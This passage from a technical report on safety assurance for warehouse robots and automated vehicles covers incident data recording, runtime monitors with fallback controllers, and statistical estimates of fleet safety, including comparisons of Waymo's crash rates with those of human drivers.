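The alternative is to save short clips around events of interest. Each robot keeps the last 20 seconds in temporary memory, which takes 1 GB, and constantly overwrites the oldest part. When a trigger fires, the robot saves those 20 seconds and the next 10. Triggers might include contact, hard braking, a lost position, a call to remote staff or an alarm from a runtime monitor. With 13 clips per robot, the fleet saves 1,300 a day:

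1,300 clips × 30 s × 50 MB/s = 1.95 TB a day.

This is about half a percent of the full volume, and the triggers determine what it contains. The dust from the earlier example, which hides one person in five from the scanners, does not set off a trigger, so the robot overwrites the recordings of those moments. Lower thresholds would not help, because the robot has no measurement to compare with them.

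The operator therefore also needs clips from moments chosen at random. Suppose the fleet saves another 1,200 clips of 30 seconds a day, which amounts to 10 robot-hours and 1.8 TB. If people step into the robot lane 30 times per 1,000 robot-hours, a month of these clips contains about nine crossings. If one person in five is hidden from the scanner, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹) that it missed at least one of the nine. Someone still has to review the clips, which must include images from a camera that the dust has not covered.

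Random clips also show what normal operation looks like. Suppose low sun appears in 40% of the clips of late braking. If it also appears in 40% of the random clips, low sun is probably irrelevant. If it appears in only 5% of them, late braking is about 13 times as frequent in low sun as at other times. A computer should pick the times of the random clips in advance, across all shifts, because a robot that saves clips only when its network connection is idle will miss the busiest hours.

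| Method | What the fleet saves | Volume per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, all data | Everything | 360 TB | Cost of storage and transfer |
| Continuous, small signals only | Logs, traces, commands and positions, at 0.2 MB/s per robot | 1.4 TB | No view of the surroundings |
| Triggered | 1,300 clips of 30 seconds | 2 TB | Leaves out whatever the robot failed to notice |
| Random sample | 1,200 clips of 30 seconds | 1.8 TB | An event that occurs once in 10,000 robot-hours turns up about once in 1,000 days |

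The sensible choice is to combine the last three, for about 5 TB a day.

### Recorders in vehicles and robots

Ordinary cars already carry an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of TRL's work for the British government, Chen and Hynd (2025) point out that EDRs typically record only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no record.

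The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs a time-stamped flag when the automated system takes or gives up control, asks the user to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, falls back to a minimal risk condition, or detects a collision or a severe fault. The flags help establish who was responsible for the driving at that moment. A triggering event such as a collision also starts a detailed recording of the vehicle's motion and sensor data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April 2026 correction to the draft UN regulation on automated driving made images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after.

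Engineers disagree about how far back a recording should reach. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE, recommends 5 seconds, on the grounds that no facts show a longer recording would change any crash analysis. The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a counterexample. American investigators found that the car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which a five-second recording would have missed, and that the software then kept changing its classification of her.

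Sampling rates also matter, because a car travelling at 50 km/h moves almost 7 m between samples at two samples a second, but only 1.4 m at ten. In March 2026 the UN expert group chose ten samples a second for the next stage of its EDR rules, although industry objected to the burden. Germany's road research institute, BASt, later argued for sampling yaw rate, the speed at which a vehicle turns about its vertical axis, at least as often. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, BASt reasoned that the higher rate cuts the uncertainty about timing from 500 ms to 100 ms, which helps investigators reconstruct a loss of control.

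The expert group has left near misses to a second phase of its DSSAD work and still has to clarify what counts as one. The European Commission has proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. For the warehouse robot 1.30 m from a person, that is 0.87 seconds. This trigger would catch many near misses, but like the warehouse triggers, it works only if the vehicle has detected the object. A trigger can also fire too often. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises a paper by two industry associations, which argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses if the vehicle must store the recordings for several months.

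In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in general. Like a flight recorder, it would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. Continuous recording avoids missed triggers, but the storage calculation above still applies to a robot with several cameras, so a practical version would have to leave out most images or overwrite them quickly.

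### Integrity, access, retention and privacy

A record is useful as evidence only if people can trust that nobody has altered it. A common safeguard is to give each log entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an entry, the hashes no longer match from that point on. The operator should send the latest hash to an outside party every day, because an insider with full access could otherwise recalculate every hash. Hashes do not show that a sensor was accurate, or that the recorder was on when it should have been.

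Records are also lost by accident. The temporary memory that holds the seconds before a trigger usually loses its contents if the power fails. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the UN group agreed in February on wording about power failures but left fire-resistant storage unresolved. Even an orderly shutdown can put records at risk. *Learning in Orbit* (2026), which describes recording ROS 2 data on a spacecraft, reports that compressing a 5 GB file to 4 GB in ground tests delayed its completion by about 10 minutes. The team also saw a risk that the database would be left in a state that made the data difficult to recover, so they switched compression off during recording and compressed the files before sending them to Earth.

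Access to the recorded data depends on who holds them and in what format. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft UN guidance under which DSSAD data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are stored on the vehicle or elsewhere. Investigators then do not have to depend on the manufacturer's software. The vehicle's display must also show when the automated system was switched on or off, but data-protection rules may restrict access to the exact times.

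Protecting privacy can make an incident harder to reconstruct. The UN rules for event data recorders exclude the date, time, location, driver's identity and vehicle identification number. That protects the driver, but investigators need other evidence to match the recording to a particular crash. In the warehouse, blurring faces is harmless for most purposes, but the blurred image differs from the one the detection network received. The operator could give analysts blurred copies and keep the originals encrypted, with a log of everyone who opens them. It might also delete clips after 90 days unless an investigation needs them, which would limit the triggered clips to about 180 TB. The operator should also rule out using clips to discipline staff for crossing the line, since workers who expect punishment have a reason to avoid the cameras or not report close calls.

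### Whether such records have been sufficient

Published evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Bédard and colleagues describe an earlier case in which one of them used tracing to investigate a mobile robot that avoided obstacles inconsistently. The fault came and went depending on how the operating system scheduled the robot's programs. Tracing showed that sensor processing and motion control were not synchronized.

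*A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) reports that 90.3% of the rows in 51 recordings from a four-legged robot repeated the previous row. New readings arrived about 50 times a second, compared with the 60 documented in an earlier release, and in one recording only 9 times a second. Two recordings contained stalls of 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. The recordings don't show whether the network lost data or a computer stalled, because they don't include the counters for received packets and errors. During the longer stall, a warehouse robot at full speed would travel 74 m while its log showed the same position on every row.

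UN Regulation No. 160, which covers event data recorders in vehicles, requires the recorder to save the failure state of a sensor that has stopped working, so that investigators can tell a fault from a missing value. A recorder can also check itself. The simulation software in *Mind and Motion Aligned* (2025) tests the recording rate of every ROS topic at each step. If any rate falls below its threshold, the software marks the recording as failed and stops. A robot in service should instead flag the fault and keep recording, because a damaged record is still more useful than none.

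The warehouse operator can test whether its records are sufficient before it has to investigate an injury. Once a month, an engineer picks an ordinary protective stop that they did not witness and tries to explain it from the records alone. Any question the engineer cannot answer points to a signal that the robots should start recording.

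## Detecting unsafe conditions on the machine and falling back

Records let an engineer explain a late stop afterward, but to protect a person in the aisle, the robot also has to detect trouble within a fraction of a second and respond before any human could. This requires runtime monitors and a fallback that still works when the robot's normal control is in doubt.

### Checking the operating conditions

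An ODD check compares current conditions with the limits the designers set. On a warehouse robot, wheel slip can indicate a wet floor, and wheel sensors measure its speed. Each check is an ordinary rule that engineers can read and test.

ODD checks typically fail on conditions that nobody can measure. For example, no sensor detects whether the person ahead has had the training the safety case assumes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, ran into the same problem with a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD requires clear daylight without fog, but their simulated images came with no weather data. The check therefore covers only the aircraft's position and attitude, and it would accept a foggy image if both were within limits.

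### Detecting unfamiliar input

A neural network tends to work less well on input that differs from its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for such input. Dario and colleagues use a simple OOD monitor that measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges. If any of these is more extreme than in almost all the training images, the monitor rejects the image.

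Another common tool is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a version for autonomous ships that predicts the vessel's next state and tests whether it would be unfamiliar, to gain time.

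The weakness of OOD detection is that a network may process unfamiliar input correctly and fail on familiar input. Dario and colleagues therefore add a monitor that compares the values in the network's last layer before the output with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The test of all three monitors used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were new to the network. On its own, the network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The percentages below are shares of all 2,212 images.

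| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors complement each other, and together they catch almost half of the errors. But they also reject 31% of the images even though the network had read them correctly, and only about a quarter of the rejected images contained an error. The scoring was strict, counting a detected runway as an error unless it overlapped closely with the real one. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

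### Estimating uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate indicates how wrong a particular output is likely to be. One method trains several networks separately and compares their outputs. If four networks place a person about 2 m ahead and the fifth places them 5 m ahead, the robot should slow down. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. Conformal prediction uses the network's errors on a set of labelled examples to widen each new prediction, for instance into a box that contains the whole person 95% of the time. That percentage holds only while new images resemble the labelled ones.

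Uncertainty estimates fail when the network is confidently wrong, or when it misses an object and so produces no output to be uncertain about. The estimate that takes the least computation, the detector's own confidence score, can be misleading. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this score on recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The study used a standard network that detects objects in laser-scanner data, and labelled every frame in which the network missed at least one road user in a strip 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. Given one frame with a miss and one without, low confidence identified the frame with the miss only 44% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to get a high score.

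Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor summarises the values inside the detector over several frames. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it ranks the pair correctly 70% of the time, compared with 69% for a matched version that uses only one frame. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the multi-frame monitor must also raise an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. About 15% of all test frames contain a miss, compared with about 18% of the frames that set off the alarm, so an operator who looked only at frames with an alarm would do little better than one who picked frames at random. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal and do not claim that it can assure safety on its own.

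### Compiling monitors from formal rules

Engineers can also write a safety requirement as a formula and have software turn it into a monitor. Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. Its main operators are G ("globally"), which means at every moment, and F ("eventually"), which means at some moment in a stated interval. A rule for the warehouse robot might be:

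G (*near* → F₍₀,₁₎ (*v* ≤ 0.5))

In words, whenever a person comes within 2 m, the robot's speed *v* must fall to 0.5 m/s or less within one second.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, uses this logic partly because it gives a number, the robustness value, as well as a yes or no. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a positive value means the signal satisfies the rule and a negative value means the signal violates the rule. Zero is inconclusive, and the size of the value shows by how much the signal passes or fails.

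For one encounter with a person, the robustness of this rule is the largest value that 0.5 − *v* reaches during the second. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s and begins to brake after 0.1 seconds. With fresh brakes it slows at 1.5 m/s², so its speed at the end of the second is 1.5 − 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.15 m/s, and the robustness is 0.5 − 0.15 = +0.35 m/s. If wear reduces the braking rate to 1.3 m/s², the robustness falls to +0.17 m/s. At 1.1 m/s² it is −0.01 m/s, and the robot breaks the rule. G takes the lowest value from all the day's encounters, so the maintenance lead can watch the margin shrink while the robot still obeys the rule. *RTAMT* (2025) describes software that monitors robustness on robots during operation.

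Sljivo and colleagues turn written rules into code that runs on their rovers. An engineer types a requirement in restricted English, for instance that whenever the quality of the position estimate becomes critical, it must recover within one second. One tool translates the requirement into a temporal logic formula and lets the engineer test it on example signals to check that it means what they intended. A second tool generates C code from the formula, along with a proof that the two match. The code uses a fixed amount of memory and runs in predictable time.

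The proof doesn't cover the choice of rule or the quality of the input. If the scanner never reports the person, *near* stays false and the monitor counts the rule as satisfied. The checking rate also matters. One monitoring program on the rovers runs only once a second, which keeps its load low, but a warehouse robot at full speed would travel 1.5 m between such checks.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

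An alarm is useful only if the machine can respond to it safely. A common arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally devised for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It works as follows:

1. A complex controller, often a neural network, proposes a speed and a steering angle.
2. A monitor predicts where this command would take the robot by the next check.
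3. If a simpler, trusted controller could still recover from there, the command goes to the motors.
4. If not, the monitor disconnects the complex controller and the trusted one takes over.
5. Control returns to the complex controller only after a minimum time, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a robot unstable even if each is stable alone.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the trusted controller does not have to do everything the complex one does. It might only brake in a straight line, which makes it much easier to verify.

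*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a delivery robot on a pavement 2 m wide. The complex controller learned to drive by trial and error, and the trusted one is a conventional path-following program. The safe region consists of the robot positions and headings from which the trusted controller reliably returns to the path, excluding any that would put the robot more than 1 m from it. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when the next step would leave this region. In simulation the robot stayed safe and performed about as well as established controllers, and preliminary field tests supported the result.

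If the safe region is drawn too cautiously, the monitor switches controllers more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the robot several trusted controllers and building a safe region to suit the situation as the robot drives. This gives the fast controller more room to operate, and the robot remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

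In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put the neural network and the safety functions on the same chip, but in separate compartments with their own operating systems. If the network crashes or its output arrives late, the monitor and the trusted controller keep running and can take over. They tested this design on a balancing pendulum and on a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the rover, they set a safety envelope that limited its speed and its distance from obstacles, rather than trying to calculate every recoverable state.

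The warehouse operator can calculate such a distance limit for a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s whose fallback is to brake to a halt with at least 0.3 m to spare. The calculation should use the weakest braking the operator tolerates, 1.3 m/s², because some robots in the fleet will have worn tyres.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next check, at ten checks a second | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 m |
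| Delay between the scan and the start of braking | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 m |
| Braking | 1.5² / (2 × 1.3) | 0.87 m |
| Margin | | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 1.47 m |

The monitor must therefore switch while a person standing still is at least 1.47 m away. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, they cover another 1.35 m in the 1.35 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the limit becomes 2.82 m.

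A robot cannot apply this limit if it cannot see that far ahead. At the end of a rack where it can see only 1 m ahead, it must already be travelling at no more than 1.1 m/s to stop with the same margin, even for someone standing still. If it approaches a blind corner too fast, a monitor cannot detect a person early enough for it to stop with that margin.

### When stopping is the hazard

A warehouse robot's simplest minimal risk condition is standing still with its brakes on. This is usually right, but a stationary machine can be dangerous. A car that halts in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. If a lost connection makes every robotaxi in a district stop at once, the cars may block an ambulance. In the warehouse, a stopped robot may stand on an escape route, and people who walk around it may step into the path of another robot.

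The fallback may therefore need a second stage. After ten seconds, the robot could test its scanner and brakes and, if both pass, creep at 0.3 m/s to a marked bay away from the escape route. At that speed it can stop within about 10 cm. If either test fails, it stays in place and signals for help. The trusted controller would then have to steer and locate the robot during this second stage, so engineers would have more to verify.

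The right fallback also depends on whether a human is in control. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an early design of SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians in a car with a driver. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. In that design, SMIRK sends the driver a request to take over when the camera images are unfamiliar. A driverless robot can hand over control this way only if someone is ready to respond.

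### SMIRK, from detection to braking

The finished SMIRK system shows how the parts work together. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it as open-source software, tested it in a driving simulator and published the safety case for its pedestrian recognition in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Its operational design domain (ODD) is a rural road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian.

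When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if confidence in the combined result is high enough.

The autoencoder is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues tested it on 158,066 images of scenes within 80 m that were held out of training. It cut false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid they had placed in the road, but the number of missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. The system still met its target, missing 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 m when up to 7% was allowed.

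The overall miss rate does not show that nearly all the additional misses involved one figure. The test images contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Counting all distances, the autoencoder added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker, probably because the training images included no construction workers. The autoencoder rejected unfamiliar input, as intended, but here that input was a person who works on roads.

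Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so a single false alarm from the autoencoder may prevent the car from braking at all. Borg and colleagues switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 m because it was too unreliable at that range.

They then ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. The construction worker appeared in four runs and was not hit, but four runs are too few to show reliably how often the autoencoder would reject him. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. SMIRK detected the pedestrian, but the car had too little distance left to slow down much and hit them at almost full speed.

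### Why most alarms are false

Runtime monitors constantly check for rare conditions, so even a good one can produce mostly false alarms. The warehouse fleet runs for 2,000 robot-hours a day, or 120,000 robot-minutes. Suppose that in one minute out of every 1,000, a robot is outside the conditions its safety case covers. The monitor detects 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Each day, it would correctly flag 114 minutes and falsely flag about 1,200.

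| | Outside the covered conditions | Within them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 114 | 1,199 | 1,313 |
| No alarm | 6 | 118,681 | 118,687 |
| Total | 120 | 119,880 | 120,000 |

Only 114 of the 1,313 alarms (8.7%) are real. Each robot raises about 13 alarms a day and saves roughly as many clips. If every alarm stops a robot for two minutes, the fleet loses 44 robot-hours a day, mostly to false alarms. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong will be tempted to reset the robot without looking, or to ask for a less sensitive monitor.

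Detecting more of the real cases hardly changes the proportion of alarms that are real, which would be only 9.1% even with perfect detection. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% has a much larger effect, as it would result in 114 real alarms and 120 false ones.

One way to get there is to require two monitors to agree. If their errors were independent and both had the original rates, there would be 108 real alarms and 12 false ones a day, so 90% would be real, but missed cases would double from 6 to 12. Errors are seldom independent, though, least of all when the same monitor checks again a moment later, since sunlight that dazzles a camera in one frame will probably dazzle it in the next. Yatbaz and colleagues found that when they extended one version of their monitor from a single frame to eight, false alarms fell only from 83% to 77% of the good frames, while the monitor still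 caught 95% of the misses. The machine also keeps moving while it waits for confirmation, and the warehouse robot travels 0.75 m in half a second.

Checking only where an error would matter also helps. SMIRK's autoencoder runs only after both the radar and the camera have indicated a possible pedestrian, so it does not run when the road is empty. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image, but the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and another object. It worked better when given only the part of the image around the detected object.

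If false alarms remain, the operator can make each one less disruptive. The robot might slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm persists or a person is near. Slowing down first is sensible only if the monitor allows for the extra distance the robot travels before it stops. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* goes further with a method that estimates the current risk from the operating conditions, known sensor faults and the monitors' results, then chooses a response to match. It demonstrates the method on a small remote-controlled car and in a driving simulator.

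### Errors that the monitor shares

A monitor can fail at the same time as the system it checks, and for the same reason. Dario and colleagues show this by adding noise, blur, fog and extra brightness to their runway images. Under the heaviest noise, the network fails on 81.6% of the images. The monitor that uses the network's internal values detects the failure on only 4.7% of all images and misses it on the other 76.9%. On clean images it did about as well as the other monitors, so a test without noise would not have revealed the problem.

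The monitor that measures image properties catches every failure under the same noise, but only because it rejects every image. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the network fails on 38.6% of the images, and this monitor catches only 6.0 of those 38.6 percentage points. Monitors of image properties and monitors of internal values therefore need separate tests for each kind of disturbance, because an average over all disturbances would hide these gaps.

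In the warehouse, a second program that uses data from the same dusty scanner will miss the same people as the first. Running that program in a separate compartment, as Nesti and colleagues do, protects it from a software crash but does not improve the scanner's data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends monitoring several things, including the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data and the model's timing and output. To check the scanner, the operator could mount a dull grey target at a known distance from each charging station. Each robot would measure the target whenever it docks. If the signal is too weak or the distance is wrong, the robot would stay out of service until someone cleans the scanner. This would reveal dust but not software that mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet. To find that error, the operator needs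 both test images of crouching workers and the comparison with the ceiling cameras.

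## Estimating fleet safety from operating data

The monitors and fallbacks on a robot deal with one encounter at a time, but the top claim in the warehouse safety case is that all 100 robots together cause fewer than one injurious contact per million robot-hours. To check a claim like this, engineers divide the number of injuries by the exposure, meaning the amount of operation during which an injury could have happened. They measure exposure in robot-hours for the warehouse and usually in miles for road vehicles.

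Injuries are so rare that the measured injury rate is weak evidence of the fleet's safety early on. Even a fleet running exactly at the permitted limit would have a 48% chance of getting through its first year without an injury, which would give a measured rate of zero.

### The rule of three

Analysts usually describe rare events with the Poisson distribution. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing *k* of them during an exposure *T* is

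P(*k*) = (λ*T*)ᵏ exp(−λ*T*) / *k*!

For no events at all, this reduces to exp(−λ*T*). An analyst who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

exp(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/*T*.

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the event rate after *T* robot-hours without an event is 3/*T*. To bring the bound down to one injury per million robot-hours, the fleet has to run for 3 million robot-hours without an injury. At 730,000 robot-hours a year, that takes 4.1 years, or longer if an injury occurs.

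| Injuries during the period | Robot-hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 6.5 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.6 years |

Safe fleets can easily fail this test too. Robots that cause an average of one injury every 2 million robot-hours are twice as safe as the claim requires, but they have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million robot-hours without an injury. Failure to prove the claim within four years is therefore only weak evidence that it is false. The robots will also have changed in that time, and the hours logged before a software update may no longer count.

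### What a month of close stops can show

Close stops have a baseline rate of one per 10,000 robot-hours, which is 100 times the maximum allowed injury rate. At this baseline rate, the operator expects 6 close stops in a 30-day month.

Suppose a fleet records 14 events in a month when 6 are expected. The Poisson probability of 14 or more is about 0.4%, so chance alone would produce such a month about once in 23 years. The 95% interval for the underlying rate is 1.3 to 3.9 times the baseline. After one month, the operator can conclude that something has probably changed.

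The 0.4% holds only if the stops are independent. A worker who steps in front of robots ten times in one afternoon to test their brakes adds ten stops to the count, all with the same cause. An analyst should therefore check when and where each stop happened and which robot was involved before relying on the probability.

The operator can estimate the injury rate only by relying on the safety case's assumption that one injurious contact occurs for every 200 close stops. At that ratio, fourteen close stops a month correspond to 1.2 injuries per million robot-hours, which is above the limit. The data show that close stops have increased, but the interval for the injury estimate runs from 0.6 to 2.0, so the operator cannot tell whether the injury rate has passed the limit.

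The assumed ratio of injuries to close stops could be wrong from the start. If it comes from other sites that recorded two injuries and 400 close stops, the 95% interval runs from one injury in 55 close stops to one in 1,650. The ratio can also change, since heavier racks would make each contact more harmful and a lower speed limit would make it less harmful. Some injuries happen without a close stop, for example when a robot doesn't detect a crouching worker and never brakes. The operator can partly test the link between close stops and injuries by checking whether the aisles with the most close stops also have the most contacts of any kind, including harmless bumps.

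Robotaxis entering closed freeway lanes are a recent example of a precursor whose ratio to injuries is unknown. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars' software in November 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes eleven times in about six weeks, without a collision or injury. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, eleven harmless entries show only that fewer than about one in four causes an injury. California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway trips without waiting for better statistics, and a spokesperson for the state's vehicle department called the trips an imminent hazard (SlashGear, *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*).

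### From Kalra and Paddock to 271 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. *CUBICS* still cites the paper to make the point that mileage alone is an impractical way to prove safety against rare catastrophic events.

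Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles of commercial service without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure is a minimum that applies only if nobody dies. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* points out that Waymo's distance is still not enough for separate statistics on fatal crashes.

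Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

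On this basis, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and about 3 serious ones where they would have had 58. If the human benchmark were exact, the 95% intervals for these reductions would be roughly 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones.

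The human benchmark is inexact, and collecting more miles of fleet data does not make it more accurate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate falls to about 2.6 per million miles, and the estimated reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. The correction is too small to explain the whole advantage, but the size of the advantage depends on choices like this one.

Waymo's researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, have published the company's methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. In the first, which covers 7.1 million miles, the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. The second covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s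 Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96% and the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars, many of which have such braking. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference in claims. How Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver remains open, because nobody records how many miles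 such drivers cover.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, carried out an independent comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then narrowed these to 736 by excluding those on private property, those in which a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris.

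Human drivers do not report every scrape, so the researchers judged from each incident's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, assuming the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo car operating without a human driver. The human benchmark was police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

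| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

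The overall ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), so the reduction is probably between 60% and 75%. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports a reduction of "roughly 65 percent" for last year, but the study's figure is 68% and its data end in 2024.

The Austin result is based on two crashes. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo could have been much better or much worse than human drivers there. Los Angeles also accounts for 41% of the human miles in the overall figure and only 10% of Waymo's, but this difference in city mix has little effect on the result. At the human rate for each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes, and its actual count of 64 is 67% lower.

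No one died in the Waymo crashes, but this is very weak evidence about the rate of fatal crashes. At the human rate of about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 on average, with a 33% chance of none. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.06 per million miles, almost three times the human rate.

Deciding which crashes a person would have reported is subjective. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for mentions of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had judged too minor, which supports their judgement without confirming each case. They could not adjust for the type of street. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars also drove more of their miles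 on such streets, that may explain part of the difference in crash rates.

The choice of benchmark area also matters. For San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues count only police-reported crashes, across an urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo estimates a 90% reduction in injury crashes for the city, and the IIHS figures give 76%.

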